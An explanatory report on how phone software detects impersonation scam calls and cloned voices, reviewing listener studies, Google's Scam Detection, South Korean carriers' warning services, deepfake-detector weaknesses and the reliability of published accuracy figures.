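# How a phone assistant should act when it suspects a live impersonation scam call

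## Impersonation calls and what a phone can do during one

In an impersonation scam call, the caller pretends to be a bank, an official, a relative or another trusted party to get money, codes or access. The scam is old and a good liar needs no equipment for it, but two techniques have made it harder to detect. Spoofing displays a false number on the recipient's caller ID, so the call seems to come from the bank or from a name in the contact list. Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular real person. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), criminals can build a convincing clone from 10 seconds of audio, which they may well find in a social media post.

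Many phones now have a phone assistant, which is software that analyses or verifies calls and can warn the user or act for them. It is hard to decide what the assistant should do when it suspects a scam, because the user is talking to someone they trust and many urgent calls about money are genuine.

Losses to impersonation scams are large, but the official figures do not separate out phone calls. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses, most often banks, and about $920 million to people posing as government. The total includes scams by text, email and social media as well as calls. Fake texts about unpaid road tolls, for example, account for part of a 40% rise in reports of government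 impersonation. The total also leaves out victims who never reported their losses. INTERPOL cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that $442 billion was lost worldwide in 2025. That estimate covers all financial fraud, including fake investments and romance fraud, so it is a very loose upper bound on losses to phone impersonation.

### Two calls, from the ring to the payment

The first example is an invented bank call. A customer's phone rings and shows the bank's number, which the scammer has spoofed. The caller introduces himself as a fraud officer and asks about a card payment to a shop the customer has never heard of. Up to this point, a real fraud department might make the same call. The customer denies making the payment. Some minutes later, the caller says that somebody has got into the account and that the customer must move the savings to a "safe" one straight away. He asks the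 customer to stay on the line and not to tell anyone at the branch, because he says a member of staff may be involved. The customer opens the bank app, types in the new account number and confirms the transfer.

The FTC counts this pattern among the costliest impersonation scams. It often begins with a fake bank security alert. The victim then moves money to "protect" it and may lose all the money they have.

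A phone could still help at several moments. Before the customer answers, it could check whether the bank is really calling. During the polite opening, it has little evidence of a scam. It gets much more when the caller demands that the customer move money, and when the bank app opens during the call. Its last chance to help is just before the customer taps the confirm button. After that, the banks have to deal with the transfer, and the money may already be gone.

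The daughter call is shorter and can be over in three minutes. A parent's phone rings and shows the daughter's name and photo. The caller sounds like her and is crying. She says she has had an accident, her card does not work, and she needs money at once. She asks the parent not to tell Dad. The parent sends the money through a payment app. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, Google, 2026) describes the same call with the roles reversed: the caller ID reads "Mom", the voice is exactly right, and the emergency is fake.

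In an impersonation call, the demand comes almost immediately, so an assistant has no slow build-up to analyse. The most promising time to detect the scam is while the phone is ringing, because if a scammer is posing as the user's daughter, the real daughter's phone is not making a call. If the assistant misses that chance, it has only the short time between the plea and the payment to act.

### Whether the parent can hear a clone

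People often cannot hear that a voice is cloned, so the assistant could help in the daughter call. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that some of the voices were artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other came from that speaker's clone, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of real people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same person" every time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and labelled each one real or AI. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give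 50%.

The 80% figure may not hold for other clones. In *VIPBench* (2026), a set of listener judgements about who is speaking, people judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be different speakers in 41% of responses. Differences in cloning software and clips could explain the gap. The lower success rate still offers little protection, since a scammer can discard a poor clone and make another before calling.

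People are close to guessing when they try to tell recent voice clones from human voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 clones. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real people human 62% of the time, a difference within the range of chance. In a repeat of the test with 50 listeners and some added generic AI voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused the same clones with 172 people aged 18 to 30, who judged 53.95% of the voices correctly. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

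Listeners did better at detecting fake voices in earlier studies. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 listening studies and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. Several of those used speech from older systems, so they are a poor guide to how well people can detect the voices a scammer can buy today.

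The voices in these experiments mostly belonged to strangers, and a parent might be better at judging whether a daughter's voice is real. The evidence on familiar voices is thin and conflicting. In one experiment that Gohsen and colleagues describe, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested 28 Spanish listeners on interview clips of Spanish celebrities, half of them cloned. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices the listeners knew and 73.9% for voices they did not, with no significant difference between the two. However, the same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and about 80% for familiar ones.

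*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closer to the case of a parent hearing a daughter than tests with celebrity voices do. In it, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and of a friend's. They found the clones no more trustworthy than the recordings, and often less so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice do seem to notice something, so a parent may well do better than the strangers in most of these tests. But giving a friend's clone a lower rating is very different from hanging up on a crying child, and none of these results shows that a parent would detect a clone reliably enough to risk savings on it.

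Detecting a fake voice is mostly harder for a parent on a real call than for someone taking a listening test. Test subjects usually know that some voices may be fake, and they hear clean audio with nothing at stake. Ivory and colleagues think detection could be substantially lower when nobody has primed the listener to be suspicious. Mild distraction may matter less than one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened and found no general loss of accuracy, though a memory task does not imitate fear for a child. A longer call can both help and mislead the parent. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips made people better at telling real voices from AI, but also more likely to accept two clips as the same person.

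Teaching people to listen more carefully has not helped much so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of clips labelled "human" or "AI". Their recorded brain activity changed afterwards, but their judgements barely improved. A parent who has learned to distrust voices may also hang up on their real daughter. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who scored 37.5%. That score sounds worse than it is, because the study counted "unsure" as a wrong answer and used generic AI voices, not clones. But for five of the eight clips recorded by real people, the most common answer was "AI".

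### What the phone has to go on

So an assistant cannot leave the job to the user's ear. It has four kinds of evidence of its own.

The caller's number is the easiest evidence to check but the weakest by itself, because spoofing forges it. Lists of known spam numbers stop some calls. *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, Google, 2025) describes a phone app that blocks calls from known spam numbers before the phone rings. Such a list would not stop either example call, because the bank's number and the daughter's number are both legitimate. Caller verification turns the number into strong evidence by checking with a second source, such as the contact's phone or the bank's app, whether the claimed caller is really calling. Google's fake call detection, for example, queries the contact's phone.

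Software can also check the voice for traces of synthesis, or compare it with a voiceprint, a numerical description of a speaker's voice used to recognise that speaker. Neither may help in the bank call, because the officer could be a man speaking in his own voice, and the customer's phone has no record of how the bank's real staff sound. A voiceprint could mislead in the daughter call. *VIPBench* warns that a bank's voice authentication system trained in the usual way would likely accept clones as the customer, and a phone that stored the daughter's voiceprint might make the same mistake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) notes that detectors of synthetic speech do well on known attacks but often fail on speech systems that were absent from their training. A synthetic voice is also not proof of fraud, since some people who have lost their speech now talk through a clone of their old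 voice.

A phone can also judge a call by what the speakers say, which is called content detection. This works well for the bank call once the officer has asked for the transfer, because a genuine bank has no reason to talk a customer into moving savings to safety. Before that point, the scammer's script and a real bank's can be identical. In the daughter's call, the words are poor evidence throughout, because a real daughter in trouble would use the same ones. Content detection also requires software to process a private conversation. On-device analysis does this on the phone, without sending audio or text to a server.

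The assistant can also look for signs of a scam in what the user does on the phone during the call, which doesn't require listening. Opening a bank app, sharing the screen and installing an unfamiliar app are all signals. Farafonova and colleagues report that Android already blocks some high-risk actions during calls, such as installing untrusted apps or disabling security settings. The user's actions provide evidence late, when the money is about to be sent, and they are ambiguous, because people also send money to their actual children while chatting with them. They are much more informative when combined with other evidence. For example, opening a bank app is more suspicious during a call that has just failed verification.

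### Six responses, in order of force

The table ranks the possible responses by how much each takes out of the user's hands.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the caller is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The call goes on as before | None |
| Warning | A message, sound or vibration signals a possible scam | A moment's alarm, and less faith in the next warning |
| Identity check | The phone verifies the caller with a second source, or prompts the user to ring back on a known number | Almost nothing in the background; an awkward interruption otherwise |
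| Friction | A pause, an extra step or a block comes before a risky act, such as opening the bank app | A late payment |
| Alerting a relative | A person the user has chosen receives a message about the call | Private business reaches a third person |
| Ending the call | The phone hangs up | The user loses a conversation that may have mattered |

The same response can do very different amounts of harm in the two calls. If the phone hangs up on a real fraud officer, the customer can call the number on the back of the card and lose only a few minutes. If it hangs up on a real daughter at the roadside with a dying battery, it does harm that a warning would not have done. Staying silent does harm only when the caller is a scammer, but the user may then lose everything in the account. A user who has grown used to warnings might even take silence as a sign that the call is safe.

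How forcefully the assistant can acceptably intervene depends on how often it is wrong, which can be measured in several ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate calls that the assistant treats as scams, and the detection rate is the share of scam calls that it catches. A high detection rate is easy to achieve if false alarms are ignored, since a phone that hung up on every caller would catch every scammer. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It matters most to someone who has just received an alert during a call, because it gives the chance that the alert is worth heeding.

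Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of analysed calls that are scams. When scams are rare among those calls, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts even if the assistant misjudges very few legitimate callers. Without improving the software, a designer can raise the base rate by analysing only calls from numbers outside the contact list. That would make the alerts more trustworthy, but the assistant would miss a scammer who poses as the user's daughter and whose call appears to come from her saved number.

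## Google's Scam Detection: a warning based on what the caller says

Google's Scam Detection runs in the phone app on Pixel phones and some Samsung models. It analyses what is said on incoming calls and warns the user if the conversation resembles a scam, but it never analyses calls from saved contacts. It does not check who is calling or delay a payment, and it leaves hanging up to the user.

### From a 2024 test to 15 markets

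Google announced the feature at its I/O developer conference on 14 May 2024 (Android Authority, *Google's AI is all set to monitor your phone calls*, 2024). Google was only testing it at that point. It gave the example of a "bank representative" who asks for an urgent transfer, a gift-card payment, or a PIN or password. The feature would analyze calls with Gemini Nano, an AI model built into the phone, and users would have to opt in.

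In November 2024, Google first released Scam Detection to English-speaking beta testers of its phone app in the US who had a Pixel 6 or newer (Google, 2024). In March 2025 the company extended the beta to all English-speaking US owners of a Pixel 9 or later. By February 2026 the feature was available on Pixels in 12 countries, and Google was bringing it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, the first phones from another manufacturer to get it. On those phones it works inside Samsung's phone app, but at launch it was limited to English speakers in the US, according to Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection is now on the Galaxy S26* (2026).

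*Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) gives the newest count of markets with Scam Detection. At the start of December 2026, the feature was available on eligible Pixels in 15 markets, with Singapore, Indonesia and Poland among the recent additions. It was also available on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the US, Canada, India and Japan.

Many phones in those markets still lack it. Outside the US, it works only on the Pixel 9 and later, and the Pixel 9a and 10a have it only in the US, according to *Use Scam Detection*, Google's help page for the Pixel version. The SIM card must be from a supported country and the phone must be in one, so a British customer would lose the warnings on a holiday in Greece. More models may follow. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27*, found older Samsung phones listed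 in test software, and Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*, found signs of a Xiaomi version. However, code in a test version doesn't guarantee a release.

### What happens during a call

Scam Detection analyses only some calls. It skips outgoing calls and calls from saved contacts. Of the rest, it analyses those that "could potentially be scams", according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, but Google has not explained how it identifies them.

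In the first beta, Scam Detection analyzed only a very narrow set of calls. In the test reported in Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), only calls from withheld numbers started the analysis. A call from an ordinary number outside the tester's contacts did not, and neither did one from a Google Voice line, a virtual number that could belong to anyone. Google has probably widened the rule since then, because it now describes a customer who got a warning during a call that seemed to come from his bank's real number.

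The phone beeps when the analysis starts and every few minutes after that. In the beta, a small shield also appeared under the caller's details. Gemini Nano does the analysis on the Pixel 9 and later, while older Pixels use smaller machine-learning models. Google found in its own beta that Gemini Nano outperformed the smaller models, but did not say by how much.

The software looks for conversation patterns common in scams. In nearly all of Google's examples, the caller demands something, such as a gift-card payment to complete a delivery or an urgent transfer after an alleged account breach. A list of forbidden words wouldn't be enough to spot these demands, because real fraud officers also mention transfers and passwords, for example when telling customers never to share their passwords. Google consulted banks and other financial institutions about the scams their customers face, so the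 software should detect familiar scams better than new ones.

If the likelihood of a scam is high, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a notice that the call may be a scam. The sound and vibration alert people who have the phone at their ear and can't see the screen. Android Authority's tester described a quick siren and intense buzzing that nobody could miss. The notice has buttons to dismiss the alert ("Not a scam") or hang up ("End call"). Google says the phone doesn't store audio or transcripts or send them to anyone.

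In the bank call, the alert would probably come around the time the officer asks the customer to move the savings. That is late but still useful, because the customer has not yet opened the bank app.

### The price of staying in the background

Users have to turn on Scam Detection in the phone app's settings, whereas Google's scam detection for text messages is on by default. Google treats the two differently because call audio normally disappears when the call ends, while text messages stay on the phone. That is reasonable, because many people would object if software analysed their calls without asking. But the feature protects only people who have heard of it and looked for it, and a customer who has never thought about bank impersonation is unlikely to have done so. Google has not published how many owners have turned it on.

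Scam Detection is also hard to turn on once a call starts to sound suspicious. The tester in 2024 found no way to start the analysis mid-call, and Google's current instructions explain how to turn the feature off for a single call but not how to turn it on for one.

Everyone on the line, including the scammer, can hear the beep that signals the feature is active. This helps the customer if it makes the scammer hang up. A more confident scammer could claim the beep comes from the bank's recording equipment, or suggest continuing on WhatsApp. Telecoms risk specialist Eric Priezkalns points out in Commsrisk's *Android Adds AI Scam Warnings for Voice and Messages* that Google's monitoring becomes useless once the victim moves to a channel it does not cover. Samsung, which has its own scam detection in South Korea, may extend its alerts to apps like WhatsApp. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026),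 in *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram*, found the plan in test software, but Samsung had not announced it.

Google also leaves the decision about the call to the user, which limits the harm from false alarms. A customer who gets an alert while talking to a real fraud officer can tap "Not a scam" and carry on. The drawback is that, in a real scam, the customer has to decide while still on the line with a skilled liar who may have been frightening them for ten minutes. The scammer can tell the customer to expect a warning and dismiss it. If the customer does so, Scam Detection does nothing to stop them from transferring money.

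### Why the daughter call gets no warning

Google has good reason to exempt calls with contacts. People have many of their most private conversations with family and friends, and few of those calls are scams. Skipping them means Scam Detection analyses fewer private conversations and has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

However, the exemption only works if the phone identifies the caller correctly, and the spoofed number in the daughter call prevents that. The parent hears no beep and gets no warning, whatever the caller says.

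Android Authority's tester raised this problem in 2024. Google has since acknowledged that scammers are turning to imitating contacts' numbers and cloning familiar voices, because many people no longer answer calls from unknown numbers. Google addresses this with a separate feature, fake call detection.

Dropping the exemption would do little to protect the parent, because the words in the daughter call don't show that the voice is cloned. The family would mainly lose some privacy and risk a false alarm about the real child.

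The exemption may do more harm in the bank call. A careful customer might save the bank's number as a contact to recognise it. If a scammer then spoofs that number, the phone would presumably exempt the call and miss a "safe account" story that it might otherwise have detected. Google could reduce this risk by exempting saved people but not saved businesses, since conversations with a bank's call centre are a smaller privacy concern than those with family. The phone would have to tell the two apart, which is not always easy.

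Scam Detection also doesn't monitor outgoing calls, so a scammer can avoid it by leaving a message about a suspicious payment and asking the customer to ring back. Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026) reported in August that a test version of the phone app contained a setting for outgoing calls, but the setting did not work yet.

### A survey, a success story and no error rates

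Google has published very little evidence that the warnings work. When it expanded the beta in March 2025, it cited its own research and a survey of beta users, and reported that such alerts had helped people be more cautious and avoid scams. It did not say how many people it surveyed, what it asked them or what the results were, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the survey was sound.

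The most detailed evidence is one customer's story in Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. Majik B., an IT professional in Sunnyvale, California, gets a call that appears to come from his bank's number. The caller knows his name and address and mentions a suspicious charge, and Majik stays on the line longer than he normally would. When a Scam Detection warning appears, he hangs up, opens his bank app and finds no fraudulent charge.

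This is close to the invented bank call, and it is encouraging that the warning worked on someone the caller had already half convinced. But Google chose the story to promote the feature, and it would not have chosen one about a customer who lost his savings after the phone gave no warning. Majik B. also says he is usually careful, and he knew how these scams work, so a warning may do less for someone who has never heard of them.

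Google also states that Scam Detection helps "millions of users", but does not explain whether these people received an alert or only turned the feature on. In the same announcement, Google reports more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That figure covers everything Android's defences block or flag, so it cannot be used to measure Scam Detection. Google also cites phone comparisons that it paid for, but the one from February 2025 was based on features that are on by default, and Scam Detection for calls is off by default.

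Google has not published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the precision of the alerts. It acknowledges on its help page that the feature is not completely accurate and cannot catch every scam. Errors are harder to count because, to protect privacy, calls are not recorded, so nobody can check afterwards whether the phone missed a scam. Still, Google could test the software on staged calls, or on recordings that victims had agreed to share, and publish the results without using any other customer's conversations.

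### How sure the phone should be before it sounds the alarm

Without error rates, the best public information about Google's threshold comes from the 2024 test. The tester's colleague called him repeatedly from a withheld number. The colleague pretended to be from Chase Bank, offered a $500 prize in gift cards in return for $200 in gift cards, and tried to get the tester to wire money to a foreign bank. The phone was analysing the calls but gave no alert on any of them, even when the tester slowly read out his Social Security number. Google then supplied a script that it was sure would trigger the alert. The script worked in one of two attempts, and in the other the line cut out briefly while the colleague was reading.

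Google told Android Authority that this caution was deliberate. It wanted the alert to sound only when there was little doubt, because people who get false alarms learn to ignore real ones. By this account, the colleague was not a realistic enough scammer. That may be true, since two journalists acting out a scam probably sound different from a criminal and a victim. This explanation is less convincing for the gift-card trick, which resembles one of Google's own examples. The test was also tiny and is now two years old, so it is a poor guide to how the feature performs today.

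Priezkalns worries about the opposite error, false alarms. He argues in Commsrisk that a siren in the middle of a call will frighten people who have never heard it, so false alarms could badly damage trust in the feature from the start. He doubts that Google can avoid them. Gmail's spam filter can scan a whole email before delivering it, has the computing power of a data centre, and has learned from about a quarter of the world's email, but it has still sent messages he forwarded from his own second account to his junk folder. A phone has to judge an unfinished conversation with far less computing power. He also warns against trusting a high success rate measured on a narrow set of English-language scams, because scammers can change their script or language.

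Research on similar systems supports this concern. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five large language models on detecting phone scams in real time. Three of them caught every scam, but a larger share of their warnings were false than in earlier work that judged conversations after they ended. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested its detector on 76 harmless conversations written to begin like scams, for example with a message to a wrong number, and it flagged five (6.6%). With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The paper treats 6.6% as a realistic upper limit for everyday use, because ordinary conversations should be easier to judge.

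Even that rate would be a problem on a phone. Suppose a phone company's software analyses 1,000 calls and 20 of them are scams. If it catches all 20 but also flags 6.6% of the legitimate calls, it produces about 65 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in four is right. A more cautious version might catch only 10 of the scams, leaving ten victims without a warning, but flag just 0.5% of the legitimate calls. That would be about five false alarms, so two alerts in three would be right. These numbers are invented, and Google's could be much better or worse.

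Google and Priezkalns agree that false alarms do a lot of harm, and the siren is part of the reason. An alert that startles people has to be right most of the time, so Google must set a high threshold, which means missing some scams. A quieter notice would do less harm when it was wrong, so the phone could show it earlier and on weaker evidence, but a customer holding the phone to one ear might never notice it.

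## South Korea's carriers: detecting scams from words and voices

South Korea's three mobile carriers, KT, SK Telecom and LG Uplus, offer apps that warn customers about a suspected scam during the call. Samsung has its own version for Korean owners of its phones. Unlike Google, most of these companies use two levels of warning, so the phone can show a milder one when the evidence is weaker. The carriers analyse the caller's voice as well as the words, which could expose a scammer before he asks for anything.

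KT has published more about its results than Google has, and it has admitted to false alarms. But its headline figure, an "accuracy" of about 90%, is hard to interpret.

### KT's three versions

KT first tried to detect scams from words alone. In a trial in late 2024, software transcribed calls in real time and a small language model checked the text for statements linked to financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. ("Voice phishing" is the usual Korean term for a phone scam.) KT launched the service on 22 January 2025 in WhoWho, a free app that works on Android phones from any carrier. The app marks suspicious calls "caution" or "danger". Like Google's feature, this version would have little evidence of a scam in the bank call until the caller asks for the transfer.

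KT released version 2.0 on 30 July 2025, adding two voice checks, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). One looks for synthetic speech. The other compares the caller's voiceprint with those of known scammers, using recordings from South Korea's National Forensic Service. Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition and Deep Voice* reported that the forensic service spent about ten months preparing the recordings. KT needed a legal exemption to use them.

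Voice matching could help a lot in the bank call. If the "fraud officer" has been recorded before, the phone could recognise him during the polite opening. It can't recognise a new scammer, or a known one who uses a cloned voice. In the daughter call, the cloned voice would resemble the daughter's, which isn't on the list of known scammers' voices.

A longer list of scammers also creates more chances for a false match. Suppose an innocent caller has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any particular scammer's voiceprint. With 1,000 voiceprints on the phone, the chance of matching at least one is about one in 1,000. KT could require a closer match as the list grows, but the phone would then miss more real scammers, especially on bad lines. *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026) reports that Korean services had issued 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts by September 2026. That total does not show how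 many of the callers were scammers.

KT released version 3.0 on 4 November 2026. It also analyses the caller's pace and tone, and it tells the user why it judged the call dangerous (차, 2026, *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*). Pace and tone might expose a bullying caller whose script is new. They are weaker evidence in the daughter call, because a real daughter who has just had an accident would sound at least as upset as a fake one.

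The explanation may be the more useful addition. If the phone shows that a request to move savings triggered the warning, the customer can check that against what the caller just said. A customer talking to a real debt collector can also see what triggered the warning and dismiss it more confidently.

### The other services and the calls they skip

All four companies analyse calls on the phone itself. The table draws on a February 2026 government overview, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*, and on later additions.

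| Service | Where it works | What it analyses | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT WhoWho | Android phones from any carrier | Words, known scammers' voices, synthetic speech, pace and tone | "Caution" or "danger" |
| SK Telecom A.Dot | Android phones and iPhones | Words and known scammers' voices | "Suspicious" or "danger" |
| LG Uplus ixi-O | LG Uplus's call app | Words, known scammers' voices, synthetic speech | Pop-up and sound |
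| Samsung Phone app | Galaxy phones in South Korea with One UI 8 or later | Words in calls from unknown numbers, and known scammers' voices | "Suspicious" or "warning" |

SK Telecom added its warnings in December 2025. The app skips calls from saved contacts and from official business numbers registered in it, according to Financial News' *SKT* (2025). This should prevent many false alarms, since real banks and delivery firms call from registered numbers. But the app would presumably also skip a fake bank call from a spoofed registered number, as Google's feature skips calls that appear to come from saved contacts.

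After SK Telecom's app warns of a suspected scam call, it labels the number as a detected scam unless the user taps "Not Voice Phishing". It warns the user again if that number calls again or the user tries to call it. A customer who agreed to call the "fraud officer" back in an hour would then have a chance to reconsider. However, if the user ignores a false alarm, a legitimate number keeps the scam label. If the scammer spoofed the number, the labeled number may belong to an innocent person.

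The app also warns if malicious software tries to redirect an outgoing call. GSMA's *LG Uplus*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, describes malicious apps that intercept calls and even send emergency calls to criminals. Customers who suspect a scam are usually told to hang up and call the bank, but a customer with such an app could dial the bank's correct number and reach an accomplice of the scammer. LG Uplus tracks the servers that spread these apps and alerts customers who have installed one. Both carriers can also notify relatives about a suspected scam call, and SK Telecom lets a user register up to 10 relatives, according to OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026).

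Samsung announced its Korean warnings in August 2025 as part of One UI 8, its version of Android. The unreleased Samsung software that Siddiqui and AssembleDebug examined would extend them to calls in other apps. It lists 14, including WhatsApp, Telegram and KakaoTalk, though Samsung could support fewer. The phone would check incoming and outgoing calls for scam conversations, known scammers' voices and AI-altered voices. KT is credited in the software for the AI-altered voice check.

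This could stop scammers from evading detection by moving the conversation to WhatsApp. But the phone would probably ask the user before checking each call, and a user who already trusts the "fraud officer" has little reason to agree. The check would help more if it started automatically when a WhatsApp call came soon after a suspicious phone call.

### How software detects a synthetic voice

A synthetic-voice detector learns from recordings labelled real or fake. It divides a call into short slices, measures each one and combines the measurements into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the phone warns the user. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but flags more real people.

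Engineers can choose what a detector measures, such as formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that make one vowel sound different from another. Many newer detectors instead use a large neural network that has learned patterns from huge amounts of speech. Neither kind needs a recording of the real daughter, because both check for traces that voice-generating software leaves in the sound.

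A phone call can erase some of those traces. Phone networks use a codec, software that compresses speech and rebuilds it at the other end, and the rebuilt sound differs from the original. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) notes that detectors trained on clean audio lose accuracy on audio compressed by phone networks or messaging apps. The study trained models on clean recordings and tested them under seven codec and channel conditions. A model that used only four statistics about the lowest formant was stable under compression, but the paper does not recommend using it alone as a detector. The model would mainly help an investigator explain why a recording seems fake.

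Results from clean recordings may therefore be too optimistic for phone calls. Podonos, which runs a public ranking of detectors, has prepared a more realistic test with two phone versions of the same 4,524 clips. One keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz and passes the sound through codecs used for landlines, older mobile networks and internet calls. The other keeps a wider range, as 4G and 5G calls do. Detectors must use their normal threshold, so the test will show how many real voices they flag as well as how many fakes they miss. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes one company's detector, described the test in November, when Podonos had published no phone results.

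Neural codecs use a neural network to turn speech into a series of codes and then rebuild the sound from them. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that they degraded detectors much more than ordinary compression such as MP3, which made detectors moderately worse.

Part of the problem is how researchers train detectors. Many new voice generators predict codes that a neural codec turns into speech. Since most of these generators are proprietary, researchers often make substitutes by passing real speech through a codec and labelling the result fake. Detectors trained this way were the most fragile in the study, because they had learned to recognise the codec instead of the fake voice. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) warns that this labelling can make detectors misjudge genuine speech. If a calling app began to compress calls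 with a neural codec, such a detector might flag every call from the real daughter as fake.

The opposite error is likely when a scammer uses a generator that wasn't in the detector's training data. *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* (2026) explains that detectors trained on the substitute examples can rely on traces specific to those examples and do worse on other codecs and on real generators. A detector on a phone would therefore need frequent updates, and it would still work less well for a while after each new generator appeared.

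*What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, 2026) compared 12 ways of representing a recording for detecting fake speech. On speech from codecs absent from the training data, the best results came from measuring what remains after software removes the voice. A detector that combined this evidence with the speech had an equal error rate 60.9% lower than its best rival's on those codecs. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. The gain may be smaller on phone calls, where compression and noise reduction also alter the background sound.

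Some voice generators make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that marks the speech as artificial. On 4 December 2026, a Korean standards body adopted a common method for testing whether software can still find watermarks in noisy or degraded audio, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다* (박, 2026). This will help carriers compare watermarking systems. Scammers can still pick a generator that adds no watermark, so a phone should never treat a missing watermark as a sign that the voice is real.

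### What KT's "accuracy" measures

KT's first results cover the two months after the launch. The company examined 1,528 calls that the app had marked "caution" or "danger" and confirmed that 392, about a quarter, were scams. In these cases the number was on a police blacklist or the caller was impersonating a prosecutor or police officer, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. KT nevertheless reported 90.3% accuracy. For the first half of 2025, it reported 14.6 million analysed calls and 91.6% accuracy.

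KT's 91.6% accuracy figure is very unlikely to be the share of all calls that the app judged correctly, which is what accuracy normally means. If the app had misjudged 8.4% of 14.6 million calls, it would have made about 1.2 million errors in half a year. Scams are rare, so almost all of those errors would have been false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with 1,528 alerts in the first two months. An app that never warned anybody would also score well above 91.6% by this measure, because nearly all calls are legitimate.

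KT might have meant the detection rate. But to calculate that, it would need to know how many scam calls the app missed, and it can't learn this by reviewing calls that triggered alerts.

The 90.3% fits best as precision, the share of alerts that were right. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* quotes a translated news report that gives it as a share of 1,528 "verifiable" detected calls. If that is right, about 1,380 alerts were correct and 148 were wrong. But outside evidence confirmed only 392, so KT counted nearly 1,000 others as correct without explaining how it checked them. Precision could be as low as 26% if all the unconfirmed calls were legitimate, or as high as 90%. Judging by the word "verifiable", KT may also have left out alerts it could not check, and those could have been wrong more often.

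KT also combines the two warning levels in its figures, so customers can't use them to judge how seriously to take each level. For example, "danger" alerts might be right nearly always and "caution" alerts only half the time.

KT estimated that its alerts saved customers 16 billion won by multiplying the 392 confirmed calls by the average loss per case in 2024, about 41 million won. This assumes that every caller would have succeeded without the alert, that every alert stopped the payment, and that each customer would have lost the average amount without it. Many people hang up on scammers without help. If only one in ten of the 392 customers would have paid, the saving would be about 1.6 billion won, even if every alert worked. KT later claimed to have prevented 71 billion won of losses in the first half of 2025.

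LG Uplus's estimate is much harder to believe. GSMA reports that the carrier detected more than 5,500 "manipulated voice" calls within a month of launching its synthetic-voice check, and that the technology prevented an estimated 290 billion won of losses. That is about 53 million won per detected call, close to the average loss for a Korean victim in 2025. South Korea lost 642.1 billion won in the first half of that year, or about 107 billion a month. If LG Uplus prevented 290 billion in a month, national losses that month would have been almost four times as high without this one feature. Some of the 5,500 calls may not have been scams, since legitimate businesses also use synthetic voices.

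KT has admitted that its app raised false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debt collection. These calls can resemble scams because a debt collector also demands money, sets a deadline and may sound threatening. Customers behind on several bills are more likely to get these false alarms, and could get so many that they learn to ignore the app.

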